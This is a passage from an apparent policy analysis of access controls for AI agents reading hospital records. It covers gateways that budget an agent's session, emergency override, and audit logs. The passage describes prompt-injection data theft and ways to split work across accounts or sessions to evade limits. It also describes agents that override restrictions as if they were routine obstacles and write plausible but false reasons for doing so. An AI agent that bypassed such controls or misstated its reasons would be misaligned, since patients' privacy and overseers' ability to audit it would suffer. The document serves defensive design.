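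Muruaga's own system places a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway keeps a history of the session. Before every action, it checks whether the action fits the declared task, whether it would complete a forbidden combination, and whether it would exceed the session's budget. A typical forbidden combination is reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the organisation. The budget sets separate limits on the depth of delegation, the total reach of the session's actions (its "blast radius"), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and computing cost.

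An administrator sets the blast radius by giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is 1 and each chart has a weight of 0.02, the session can open fifty charts. Sub-agents inherit the amount already used, so if the referral agent has opened thirty charts, its helper can open at most twenty. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows from one step of a delegation chain to the next, but the proof covers a single chain. If the referral agent had two helpers working in parallel, each could open the remaining twenty charts unless the gateway kept one count for both.

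Most of Muruaga's tests concerned forbidden combinations. The public benchmark InjecAgent supplied 544 attempts to steal data, all of which succeeded without the rules and none with them. After Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded again. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that the guarantee assumes both an adequate list and a gateway that decides on one request at a time. The rules were much less effective against 510 attempts to cause direct harm. Of these, 60.4% still succeeded because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

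Muruaga also simulated an agent under an attacker's full control by inserting the attacker's chosen action into its run. The gateway stopped every attempt to send data out, whereas 75–100% of attempts had succeeded without it, depending on the setting. But the gateway also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright.

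This is good evidence that tracking an agent's past actions can stop it from reading something secret and then sending it out, but much weaker evidence about bulk access. None of the benchmarks involves an agent that opens 10,000 charts, and in the clearest test of a numerical limit, the gateway blocked a third money transfer when the budget allowed two. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, ToolFence, that also checks whether an agent's calls stay within assigned budgets. A hospital would need to know how often a realistic limit on the number of charts opened interrupts ordinary work.

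### Large jobs and divided jobs

A simple daily limit on records has to be high enough for the largest legitimate job. Suppose a hospital asks an agent which of its 20,000 diabetic patients have missed an eye examination. With a limit of 200 a day, the work would take more than three months, but a limit of 20,000 would have let the thief at Montefiore take every stolen record in an afternoon. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. According to O'Brien's *Transcript*, a forensic examiner at Manning's pretrial hearing agreed that Wget is a data-mining tool and that data mining is a key part of an analyst's job.

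Dividing the work among accounts gets around the limit, since ten accounts limited to 200 charts each can open 2,000 in total. At Memorial, the access was already spread over several accounts. Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* reports that an internal investigation found improper access by 12 users at affiliated offices. Muruaga's system has a similar gap because its history covers only one session. Of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed against it, one succeeded, by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

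A network makes it even easier to divide a large request into small ones. If the Ohio clinic's agent requests the records of 10,000 patients from 100 hospitals, each hospital may see only 100 requests and notice nothing odd. The QHINs are in a better position to count the requests, since TEFCA sends each patient-matching request to all of them. Any QHIN could notice that a clinic with 3,000 patients had asked about 10,000 people. But if the clinic also sent queries through Carequality, each framework would have only part of the total unless the two compared figures.

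Supporters of cumulative limits can answer both objections by attaching the budget to a task and a patient list, so that it no longer belongs to an account. For task t, let L(t) be the list of patients, n(t) the number of requests so far by every account working on the task, including the current one, and N(t) the limit. The gateway then allows a request about patient x only if

p ∈ Perm(a), x ∈ L(t) and n(t) ≤ N(t).

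Ten accounts that work on the same fifty referrals share one list and one count, so splitting the work among them does not get around the limit. An agent could still get around it by creating new tasks, so the list has to come from a system the agent cannot change, such as the appointment book or the clinic's signed referral orders.

This would have worked well against the hospital thefts. The stolen login at Memorial belonged to a former employee, who had no current tasks, so it would not have opened any records. The Montefiore clerk would have needed an average of 69 new patients a day on the list, which is probably more than one hospital wing admits. Snowden is a harder case because an administrator may be able to alter the list, although a list of files for each transfer would have excluded his colleagues' personal drives.

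For the diabetes job, the list would still contain 20,000 names. The hospital could limit the harm by showing the agent only what it needs about each person, which is little more than the date of the last eye examination. Those dates are much less valuable to a thief than the patients' charts.

The list also needs exceptions. An agent preparing a newborn's referral may find it needs the mother's chart, and a person would have to approve the addition. If additions were frequent, people would again approve them without reading them. The list protects other organisations' patients only if the asking organisation is honest, since a company like GuardDog would write its own list.

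Some tasks cannot start from a list of the records the agent will need. Outbreak investigators search records to find out who the patients are, and an intelligence analyst often cannot name the relevant documents before reading them. For these tasks, a hospital or agency can set a modest initial limit on how many records the agent may open, have a person review what it has opened when it reaches that limit, and then decide whether to allow more.

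## Whether emergency override works when an agent asks

Any limit on which charts an agent may open will sometimes block one needed to help a patient, as limits on hospital staff already do. If the system wrongly refuses a doctor, the patient may die, whereas if a nurse reads a colleague's chart out of curiosity, the hospital can at least investigate the harm. This is the argument for break-the-glass, the emergency override. *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues) describes it as mandatory in emergencies but also as a serious weakness in the system.

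HIPAA requires US hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary health information "during an emergency", but does not specify what those procedures are (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). The surrounding access control rule covers "persons or software programs", but its wording does not oblige a hospital to let software use the emergency procedures, so an override that only people can use would seem to comply. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) proposed dropping emergency access from the certification requirements for health record software, but hospitals would still have to meet the HIPAA requirement.

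*Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, from the health data standards body HL7, says a record system must log every successful emergency override, with the time, organisation, system, network address and reason. The system has to record the user's identity only if it is known, so an entry without a name can still comply. The requirement doesn't cover users who see the override warning and decide not to continue.

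### How often staff override, and who checks

Some of the most detailed figures come from the São João hospital in Porto, the second largest in Portugal. A 2005 law restricted genetic information to specialists, and the hospital chose 11 doctors who could open genetic reports directly. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes the system that everyone else used from May 2009. When a doctor outside the group requested a genetic report, a window explained the law and the possible consequences. The doctor could turn back, or give a reason and open the report. The two ready-made reasons were, in effect, that the doctor belonged in the authorised group or needed the report urgently, and there was a box for writing another. Every week the system emailed a summary to the doctor's superior.

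In the first 15 weeks, doctors outside the group tried to open a genetic report 385 times and went ahead 208 times (54%). Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, followed the system to the end of 2012 and found 3,071 overrides in 5,608 attempts (55%). They count the other 45% as accesses that the warning prevented, which probably overstates its effect. The three people who overrode most often also turned back often, one of them about half the time, and they may have tried again later.

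Users often overrode the warning. Users outside the group made 842 of the 1,001 views of genetic reports (84%) before the warning was introduced, and 3,071 of 3,638 (84%) afterwards. The warning may still have had some effect, because the number of genetic reports nearly tripled while these users' monthly views rose by only about half.

The reasons users gave for their overrides would not have helped a reviewer much. One of the three frequent users chose "urgent" for 134 of 137 overrides, another claimed every time that they belonged in the authorised group, and the third wrote 124 times that they had requested the test. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether these reasons were true, and despite the weekly emails, they asked whether anyone was following them up.

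Norwegian hospitals used exceptions even more freely. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined one hospital's logs and found that staff used the exception mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Røstad and Edsberg also judged that auditing the log was infeasible. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

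Most of those were probably not emergencies. In Norwegian record systems, "actualised" access lets staff who give a reason open the chart of someone who is awaiting admission, has gone home or is on another ward. Emergency access is a separate right that covers all patients, including those in psychiatric care. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, examined both at four hospital trusts in 2014 in *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. At all four, the software accepted any word, or even a single character, as the reason. The University Hospital of North Norway had checked its logs 45 times in three years, and St. Olavs in Trondheim checked its logs about ten times a year. Oslo University Hospital recorded more than 100 million chart openings a year and mostly checked the logs of well-known patients and of those who complained. Bergen did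 better, reviewing emergency access every month.

Overrides look rare in My Health Record, Australia's national system of patient summaries, but few records had restrictions to override. Patients can set a code that restricts which organisations see their record, and clinicians may override it if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) reports that overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, which was still only about 0.1% of all accesses. Patients had set a code on only 0.1% of records. Just 8.2% of the overrides opened a record with such restrictions, so clinicians apparently didn't need the override in the rest.

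The agency that runs My Health Record asked for a written explanation of every override. Some organisations never replied, and some of the replies suggested a breach of the law. Neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports a more recent survey, by the regulator itself, of 300 clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override in 2022, according to the central logs. Of the 222 that answered a question about how often they had used it, 145 said they never had. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Among the 89 with a policy of recording each override, almost half kept no such record. By then, the override was being used 6,557 times a year nationally, or about 546 times a month.

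The central agency could see that an override had happened but had to ask the clinic why, and most of the clinics didn't know about the override. Other federated networks could easily have the same problem.

### Whom the penalty reaches

The threat of review deters misuse if the expected penalty outweighs the temptation. Let q be the chance that somebody reviews an override and recognises it as wrong, F the penalty, and B whatever the user gains from seeing the chart. A user who weighs these up will refrain when

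q × F > B.

The penalty can be severe. At the University Hospital of North Norway, 22 recorded breaches of the rules on patient records led to two dismissals and nine written warnings. The chance of review is the weaker deterrent in most of the hospitals and clinics described above.

F is zero for the agent itself, so the penalty can affect its behaviour only through the person answerable for it, such as the account's human owner. If the agent makes m wrongful overrides a month and the hospital holds the owner responsible for each, the owner faces an expected monthly penalty of m × q × F. The owner has a reason to restrain the agent if this penalty outweighs the burden of doing so, and could remove its override permission, test it on restricted charts or switch it off. Since m may be large, the owner could have a stronger incentive than any single employee. But the incentive disappears if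 the log records only a shared account, or if managers treat the agent's overrides as a software fault for which nobody is to blame.

Even a well-motivated owner may act too late. If reviewers check a random tenth of all overrides, they have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of checking at least one of 20 wrongful overrides by the same person. An employee might take months to reach 20, which gives reviewers time to step in after the third or fourth, but an agent could reach 20 in a minute. At Porto, an agent that started just after one weekly email and overrode once a minute could have opened all 7,774 genetic reports more than a day before the next email.

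### A reason costs an agent nothing

Having to type a reason discourages people partly because it takes effort, and partly because a false reason is a lie recorded under their name. An agent can write one instantly and has no reputation to protect. The Norwegian systems would have accepted a single full stop. If a hospital required more, a language model could write a different, specific and plausible reason for every chart, perhaps citing a real test order it found there. Reviewers would then lose easily noticed clues such as a blank box or the same sentence entered 124 times.

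An agent may invoke an emergency override without intending to deceive anyone. Agents constantly run into obstacles such as a missing field or an expired login, and much of their value comes from getting past them without help. A break-the-glass window resembles these obstacles because it displays a notice that access is restricted and lists what the user must supply to continue. An agent told to prepare a complete summary may supply it and carry on, treating the override as one more step.

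Developers can, and probably should, train or instruct an agent to stop at such a window, but it's safer if the agent's account has no permission to override.

The hospital studies and audits above concern human staff, and none of them reports an override by an AI agent. The argument therefore rests on how the control works, not on records of agents misusing it. A hospital could get direct evidence fairly cheaply by giving agents ordinary tasks on invented charts, some of which are restricted, and recording how often the agents override the restrictions and what reasons they give.

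*Myth or fact?*, a news article from the American Medical Association (Henry, 2025), explains that US record systems can ask for additional authentication as well as a reason for an override. This feature might carry over well to agents. Asking for the password again won't stop an agent that has it stored, but a code sent to a doctor's phone would, and it would turn the override into a request for human approval.

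### An unconscious patient at 3 a.m.

Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious woman to an emergency department at 3 a.m. One doctor is on duty, and an agent is compiling the woman's medical history. Her restricted psychiatric file lists lithium, and lithium poisoning can cause a coma.

If the hospital gives agents no override, the agent reports that a restricted file exists and the doctor overrides the restriction, which might take a minute. The main danger is that the agent's summary doesn't mention that it was refused access. "No current medication found" would be worse than no summary, because the doctor might stop looking. The record system should therefore show the notice of a restricted file directly to the doctor. A ban on agent overrides also works badly if the doctor is busy resuscitating another patient, since the file stays closed until a person is free to open it.

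The hospital could instead let the agent ask and have a person confirm. The doctor's phone would show the patient's name, the file and the agent's reason, and one tap would open the file. This could be quicker than a ban because the agent has already found the file. It also makes a person responsible before the file opens, and the log can name both the agent that asked and the doctor who agreed. If the agent is wrong about the emergency, the doctor can refuse. A doctor whose hands are full can't tap a phone, so a nurse in the room would need to be able to confirm too.

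A limited override lets the agent open the file by itself and immediately sends an alert. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a similar override for human staff. A professional can open a patient's record without consent, for example when the patient is unconscious, and the access lasts until the professional logs out. The system emails the patient if they are registered, and the organisation's privacy officer receives a report of all such accesses.

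Those limits would need some changes for an agent:

- An agent may never log out, so its access should expire after a fixed time, such as fifteen minutes.
- The patient can't read an email while unconscious, and the privacy officer may not see the report until morning. The alert should also go to someone on duty who can suspend the agent.
- The access should belong to that agent alone. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's "actualised" access opened the chart to other staff for 24 hours.

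A limited override lets the agent warn the doctor about the lithium even if all staff are busy, but it also lets a mistaken agent read a restricted file before anyone has agreed. The hospital could reduce that risk by allowing overrides only for patients whom staff have registered as emergencies. An instruction hidden in a scanned letter could not then create an emergency, provided the agent cannot edit the register. The system could also block the agent's next override until somebody has acknowledged the last alert, so that a runaway agent would expose only one restricted file before a person responded. This rule might delay help for a second unconscious patient, so an emergency department might reasonably allow two or three overrides before requiring an acknowledgement.

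This is harder if the psychiatric file is at another hospital. The agent's query would need an emergency assertion like the one in Carequality's 2023 policies, and the responding hospital could not independently check that a doctor had confirmed it.

### Confirming by habit

The usual objection to human confirmation is that overloaded staff will approve whatever appears on the screen. Hospitals have often seen this with other warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that numerous studies have found that clinicians often override alerts in software that supports their prescribing decisions.

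Automated medicine cabinets are a closer parallel because they have an override for urgent cases, which lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides and even "habitual overriding". Queues and confusion about the rules contributed. One study in the review suggested tying the override to a specific medical indication, which is similar to tying an agent's override to a registered emergency.

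The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite for a coding agent may reflect the same habit, but it does not prove carelessness. If 93% of the requests were proper, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve that many. A hospital needs to know how often its staff refuse requests they should refuse. It could measure this by occasionally inserting a false request for an invented patient and seeing who approves it.

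Staff are more likely to read override requests that come rarely, and how often they come depends largely on the ordinary access rules. At the Australian rate of 0.1%, an agent that opens 200 charts a day would ask for an override about once every five days, and a doctor could give each request proper attention. If half of the charts needed an exception, as in the Norwegian figures, the agent would ask 100 times a day, and no doctor would read all of those requests.

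A hospital should correct its ordinary rules before it asks anyone to approve exceptions. At Porto, users justified 525 of the overrides by saying they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. If those statements were true, letting doctors see the results of tests they had ordered would have removed about a sixth of all overrides. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, argues for this approach more generally, with access that adapts to the process of care. According to Henry, the AMA also objects to hospitals putting break-the-glass on every employee's chart, because HIPAA doesn't require it and the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients.

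Most agents probably need no override. An agent that prepares referrals or bills during office hours can leave a restricted file for a person to open. Having a person confirm each override makes sense when an agent works alongside a clinician and seldom requests one. A limited override seems worth the risk only in places like an emergency department, where a few minutes can decide whether a patient lives and where someone on duty can stop the agent.

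## Whether audit logs still detect and attribute misuse

Staff on duty can stop an agent they are watching, but everyone else learns of misuse from the audit log. Hospitals use the log to find improper access among millions of ordinary entries and to identify who was responsible. It may do only one of these. For example, if a nurse uses a colleague's login to look up a neighbour, a reviewer may notice the lookup but blame the colleague.

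A complete log does not help detect misuse if nobody reads it. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes an emergency-room employee who sold patients' details from late 2009 to mid-2011 to a manager whose staff then offered those patients chiropractic and legal services. The hospital dismissed him in July 2011 for improperly opening the record of a doctor who had been shot dead in the hospital's car park. It did not check which other records he had opened, so it missed his other misuse.

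### What HIPAA requires of a log

HIPAA's security rule requires a hospital to give each user a unique name or number so that it can identify and track them (unique user identification). The rule also requires audit controls, which "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. Bluesight's *Illuminating a Black Box in Healthcare* quotes a further duty to "regularly review" these records, though the quoted text sets no interval.

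Partly because of these rules, virtually all US record systems log at least the user, the patient's record, the time and the action, according to Rule, Chiang and Hribar in *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity*. Those four facts are enough to answer the questions such logs were designed for. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* gives two examples from an IHE audit standard: which patients' records a given user opened, and which users opened a given patient's record. Neither question covers why the user opened the record, or on whose instructions.

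HIPAA defines a user as a "person or entity with authorized access" and does not mention AI agents. If a clinic lets an agent use the referral coordinator's login, it can no longer track what the coordinator personally did, even though it could argue that the coordinator is still the only user. The purpose of giving each user a unique name is to make that tracking possible.

### Rules about neighbours and colleagues

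Many hospitals look for misuse with rules that flag suspicious relationships between employees and the patients whose records they open. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with the access log to find employees who opened the chart of a co-worker, a relative, a neighbour or a VIP.

Such relationships are common in a hospital whose staff live nearby and go there for their own care. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested rules of this kind on 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. Some of the high-risk flags occurred more often than the researchers expected in theory, and five simple clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of flagged accesses. These percentages are minimums, so the remaining accesses were not necessarily improper. A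 reviewer who relied on the flags alone would have spent much of their time on accesses made for ordinary clinical work.

These rules have a gap when an agent uses its own account, because the agent has no relatives and no home address to compare with the patient's. A nurse who wants to read a neighbour's chart could ask the agent for a summary, and the neighbour rule would not flag it, though it would have flagged the same access under the nurse's own login. Separate accounts for agents, which identity specialists recommend, can therefore make this kind of misuse harder to detect unless the log also names the person who gave the instruction.

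### Finding a reason for each access

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for evidence that an access was proper, rather than improper, so that reviewers could concentrate on the accesses without such evidence.

The evidence is usually elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Dr Dave opens Alice's chart, the software looks for a chain of records that connects Alice to Dr Dave. The simplest chain is an appointment, which explains the access if

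Log.Patient = Appointment.Patient and Appointment.Doctor = Log.User.

Longer chains use other records. A radiologist may never have an appointment with Alice, but an order for her X-ray can connect them. A nurse may appear in neither the appointment nor the order, so Fabbri and LeFevre also grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' charts. Alice's appointment with a doctor in the nurse's group then explains the nurse's access.

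They tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Basic explanations covered 90% of accesses, but mostly because the same user had opened the same chart before. When a user opened a chart for the first time, an appointment, visit or document linked the patient to that user in only about 11% of cases. With the staff groups added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week.

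That figure includes repeat accesses, but having opened a chart before is weak evidence of a proper reason to open it again. If someone snoops on Monday, a second look on Tuesday counts as explained. An agent's repeated visits to a chart it should never have opened would also count as explained.

To check for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. With the broader staff groups, over 90% of the first accesses that the method explained were real. But real snoopers don't choose patients at random. If a nurse's former husband has an appointment in the nurse's department, the method will probably explain the nurse's access to his chart.

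*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations. Fabbri also founded a company to sell the method, and Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) repeats the developer's own claim that the method filters out 95–99% of accesses. Even at 99%, a week with 8 million accesses would leave 80,000 for someone to review.

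### Detectors that learn what is normal

More recent research uses machine learning to find unusual accesses. The published scores are high, but they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a working hospital.

*Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports 98.96% accuracy on labelled data from a UK hospital. Accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare. If 800 of 8 million accesses were improper, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

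*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct log entries, on the principle that it would reconstruct unusual entries badly. The network caught 106 of 113 anomalies and raised 9 false alarms among 1,887 normal entries, so 92% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers generated the log themselves and planted the anomalies, which made up nearly 6% of the test entries. They note that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of entries in real systems.

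Very few studies cover more than one organisation. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated 500 sessions, 99 of them anomalous, among eight providers. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of the alarms were correct, which implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 normal sessions. A machine-learning method raised fewer alarms but missed some anomalies.

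The strongest warning sign in Hoang's simulation was access outside office hours by an organisation that did not hold the record. In a federated network, every ordinary query comes from another organisation, and a clinic may well run its referral agent overnight. A detector that relied on this sign would flag the agent's routine work.

Hospitals can rarely share real logs because of privacy and liability concerns, as Hoang notes, so researchers often test detectors on invented or heavily anonymised data.

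Studies of clinical work use real logs, but few check their measurements against another source. Rule, Chiang and Hribar reviewed 85 such studies and found that 19 had validated their measures, only 9 of them by watching what staff did. Estimates of the time clinicians spent in the record system ranged from 43% too high to 33% too low. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) covers 102 further studies, 40 of which used measures from the software vendors.

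Detecting misuse requires interpreting the same raw entries used in these studies, which were not about misuse. Some of the usual interpretations depend on the user being human. For example, researchers have treated a five-minute gap as the end of an activity and a six-hour gap as the end of a shift.

### One real case in a hundred alerts

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a hospital system records 8 million accesses in a week, 800 of them improper. A detector catches 95% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. With N accesses, M of them improper, a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f,

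real cases caught = sM, and total alerts = sM + f(N − M).

Now suppose agents raise the volume tenfold without adding any misuse.

| | 8 million accesses | 80 million accesses |
|---|---|---|
| Improper accesses | 800 | 800 |
| Real cases caught | 760 | 760 |
| False alarms | 79,992 | 799,992 |
| Total alerts | 80,752 | 800,752 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.94% | 0.09% |

If each alert took five minutes to review, the smaller workload would occupy about 170 full-time reviewers and the larger one nearly 1,700. For half of the alerts to be real misuse, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 proper accesses at the lower volume, or one in 105,000 at the higher volume.

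The assumed 800 improper accesses a week may be too many. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorised access in the first seven months of 2018, or about 15 a week. Some may have opened several charts, and the system presumably missed other employees. But if improper access is rarer than assumed, an even smaller share of the alerts will be real.

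If Iqbal and colleagues' detector kept its detection and false-alarm rates in the 8-million-access example, it would catch about 750 improper accesses and raise about 38,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct would fall from 92% to 2%.

If agents misused records at the same rate per access as staff, 0.94% of alerts would still be real, but reviewers would have ten times as many to read.

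### Checking an agent's work against its task

The calculation is based on a human reviewer assessing each access separately. Supporters of logging for agents can reply that software could check most of an agent's accesses, because an agent can record much more about its work than a person does.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC, 2026) tells staff that its record system logs every keystroke, but keystrokes wouldn't show why a nurse opened a chart. Fabbri and LeFevre considered asking staff to enter a reason for every access but thought this would burden them too much. An agent can log its instructions, its plan and the order it is working on for every access, with almost no added burden.

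At the Ohio clinic, each of the fifty referrals has an order in the clinic's system. Software could treat the agent's access to a chart as explained if

- the patient is the one named in the order,
- the order was open at the time, and
- the agent was working for somebody responsible for that order.

The fifty expected lookups would pass, and access to a fifty-first patient's chart would stand out immediately. This is explanation-based auditing with better data, because the software no longer has to infer which appointment or colleague led to the access.

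Reviewers could also judge whole tasks. If the extra 72 million accesses in the example came in tasks of fifty, a false-alarm rate of 1% across the 1.44 million tasks would produce 14,400 false alarms, compared with 720,000 if reviewers judged each access separately at the same rate. But reviewers could miss one improper lookup among 49 proper ones, so the software should still check each access and then present each task's failures together.

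This method depends on good records of orders. If 0.1% of agents' accesses had no matching order, perhaps because a doctor gave an instruction by phone, 72,000 accesses a week would remain unexplained. The method also works poorly for open-ended jobs such as tracing an outbreak. It cannot detect an agent that opens the right chart and then sends the contents to the wrong person, unless the log also records what the agent does with the data.

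### Whose name is in the log

After the software finds the fifty-first lookup, someone has to determine who was responsible. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has two types of record that can help.

An AuditEvent describes an event in a system, such as a user opening a chart. Its main fields are the action, the time, the outcome, the system that reported the event and the data involved. It also lists the participants, which FHIR calls "agents" even when they are people or organisations. An AI agent would normally appear as a device. Each participant has a `who` field for its identity and a `requestor` field that shows whether it started the event. Release 5 of FHIR, published in 2023, added a `basedOn` field that can point to the order behind an event. In Release 4, a clinic can instead list the order among the data involved.

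A Provenance record identifies a piece of data, the participants who produced it, and any sources they used. Its `onBehalfOf` field names the person or organisation for whom a participant acted. The Provenance record for a referral letter could show that the referral agent wrote the letter on behalf of the coordinator, using a particular imaging report.

AuditEvent can list the lookup agent, the referral agent and the coordinator as participants in the same event, but it has no `onBehalfOf` field or other standard field to show who delegated to whom. A Provenance record can show this, but systems normally create one when data is created or changed, and snooping usually involves only reading. A clinic that wants to record the whole delegation chain for every lookup must add it to the AuditEvent or keep a link to the delegation token.

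The three ways of running the agent leave different records in Ohio and Arizona:

| How the agent works | The clinic's log | What the Arizona hospital sees |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's login | The coordinator opened the record | The coordinator's name, user ID and role, and the clinic |
| Its own account | The referral agent opened the record | A software account and the clinic, if the clinic fills in the user field that way |
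| Delegation chain | The lookup agent opened the record for the referral agent, which was working for the coordinator on order 4417-R | The same as for the agent's own account, unless both sides have agreed on extra fields for the chain |

In the first case, the clinic's log is misleading. An innocent coordinator would have trouble proving that the agent opened the fifty-first chart, and a guilty one could blame the agent. In the second, the reviewer knows which agent acted but may not know which of twenty staff gave it the task. The log connects the access to both a person and a task only in the third case.

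Dantuluri and Sundi examined four common agent systems and found that none provided, by default, a complete, tamper-evident log that traced each action through the delegation chain. Their own broker records the chain with every tool call.

Even a correct chain shows only whose authority the agent used, and that person may not have intended the access. In testimony to a federal committee, Epic set apart "deliberate access", in which a user searches for a patient and knowingly opens that patient's record. The coordinator who requested fifty referrals may not know that the agent opened a fifty-first chart. The agent may have made a mistake or followed an instruction injected into a scanned letter, or the coordinator may have asked for the chart. To tell which happened, a reviewer needs the coordinator's exact words and what the agent read just before the lookup.

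The log also has to identify somebody who can respond. At the medical centre with 444 flagged employees, researchers randomly chose 219 to receive an email warning on the night of the access. Nobody would read an email sent to an agent's account, so the warning would have to go to the person who set the task or to the agent's owner.

### Whether the agent's reasons count as evidence

Suppose the log contains the agent's own explanation for the fifty-first lookup: "Reviewed sister's results because family history is relevant to cardiac risk." This is medically sensible, so a program that checked only for plausibility would accept it, even though an injected line in a scanned letter caused the lookup.

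An agent's explanation of its actions comes from the party under investigation. It may be wrong even if nobody has attacked the agent, because a language model can give a plausible reason afterwards that omits what actually influenced its actions. A hospital should therefore give more weight to records that the agent could not write or change.

The best evidence of why the agent made a request is the order in the clinic's system, if the agent isn't permitted to create or edit orders. The coordinator's instruction is nearly as good if separate software stored it when it arrived. A gateway's record of the agent's requests reliably shows what the agent did, but not why.

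The agent's plan is more useful if the software saves it before the agent opens any charts, because text in the charts cannot have influenced it yet. A later departure from the plan is then a reason to look more closely, though most departures will be innocent, as when a chart mentions a scan at a third hospital. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is the weakest evidence. It can help a reviewer decide where to look, but software should not close an alert because of it.

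Detailed logs carry a privacy risk. If the clinic saves every instruction and every passage the agent reads, the log will contain much of the patients' charts, and a curious reviewer or a thief could learn a great deal without opening a chart. Instead of saving the passages, the clinic could store references to the documents the agent read, such as a document number and version, and let a reviewer open the text only during an investigation.

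### When each organisation holds part of the trail

The Ohio clinic's log can show the coordinator, the agent and the order. The networks in between record which systems exchanged messages and when, but they should not store the contents of a successful patient match. The Arizona hospital records which documents it released, under its own number for the patient. An investigator needs all of these records to trace one lookup from the instruction to the document.

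The simplest way to join the logs is a shared identifier that travels with the request and appears in every log. Without one, the investigator has to match entries by time, organisation and patient details, so accurate clocks matter. ONC (2020) requires certified record software to take log times from a clock synchronised over the network.

Agents make it harder to match log entries by time. If a coordinator sends one query every five minutes and the two organisations' clocks differ by up to five seconds, an entry in Arizona has only one plausible match in Ohio. If an agent sends one query a second, each entry has about eleven plausible matches, and the investigator has to tell them apart by patient details that the organisations may have recorded differently.

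A shared identifier doesn't help if the asking organisation falsifies its log or refuses to share it. The clinic could make later changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. If eᵢ is the new entry and H is a function that turns data into a short code, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes every code after it. If the clinic sends its latest code to its network once a day, it cannot rewrite last month's log undetected, because the codes would no longer match the ones the network holds. This proves that nobody has altered an entry since the clinic sent the code, but not that the entry was true when the clinic wrote it. A company that lies about its purpose can still keep a correctly linked log of false reasons.

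The other organisations' logs can at least confirm how many requests were made in a company's name. In SelfRx's case, that number conflicted with the company's statement that it had asked about only 21 patients. To find out who had used SelfRx's directory entry, an investigator would need the login and connection records of whichever system sent the requests.

Denmark has checked the purpose of accesses by comparing them with records that the doctor requesting the data does not control. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes a system that looked for evidence of a treatment relationship in hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners, and a national database of referrals to specialists. If a general practitioner or specialist opened a citizen's data without such a relationship, the citizen received a letter. Auditors also checked a random sample of the logs and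 found a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence.

This is Fabbri and LeFevre's idea applied to a whole country, and it would suit agents well because software could check an agent's ten thousand lookups against referrals and payments as easily as a doctor's ten, without relying on the agent's own explanation. The United States has no single set of records that covers every patient, but insurers know which clinics have billed for which patients. A network could take a sample of the patients a clinic had asked about and ask insurers to confirm that the clinic had treated them. Bills often arrive weeks after the query, and some patients pay in cash, so a missing bill would be a reason to ask the clinic for other proof of care before cutting it off.

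## What agents have done in early deployments

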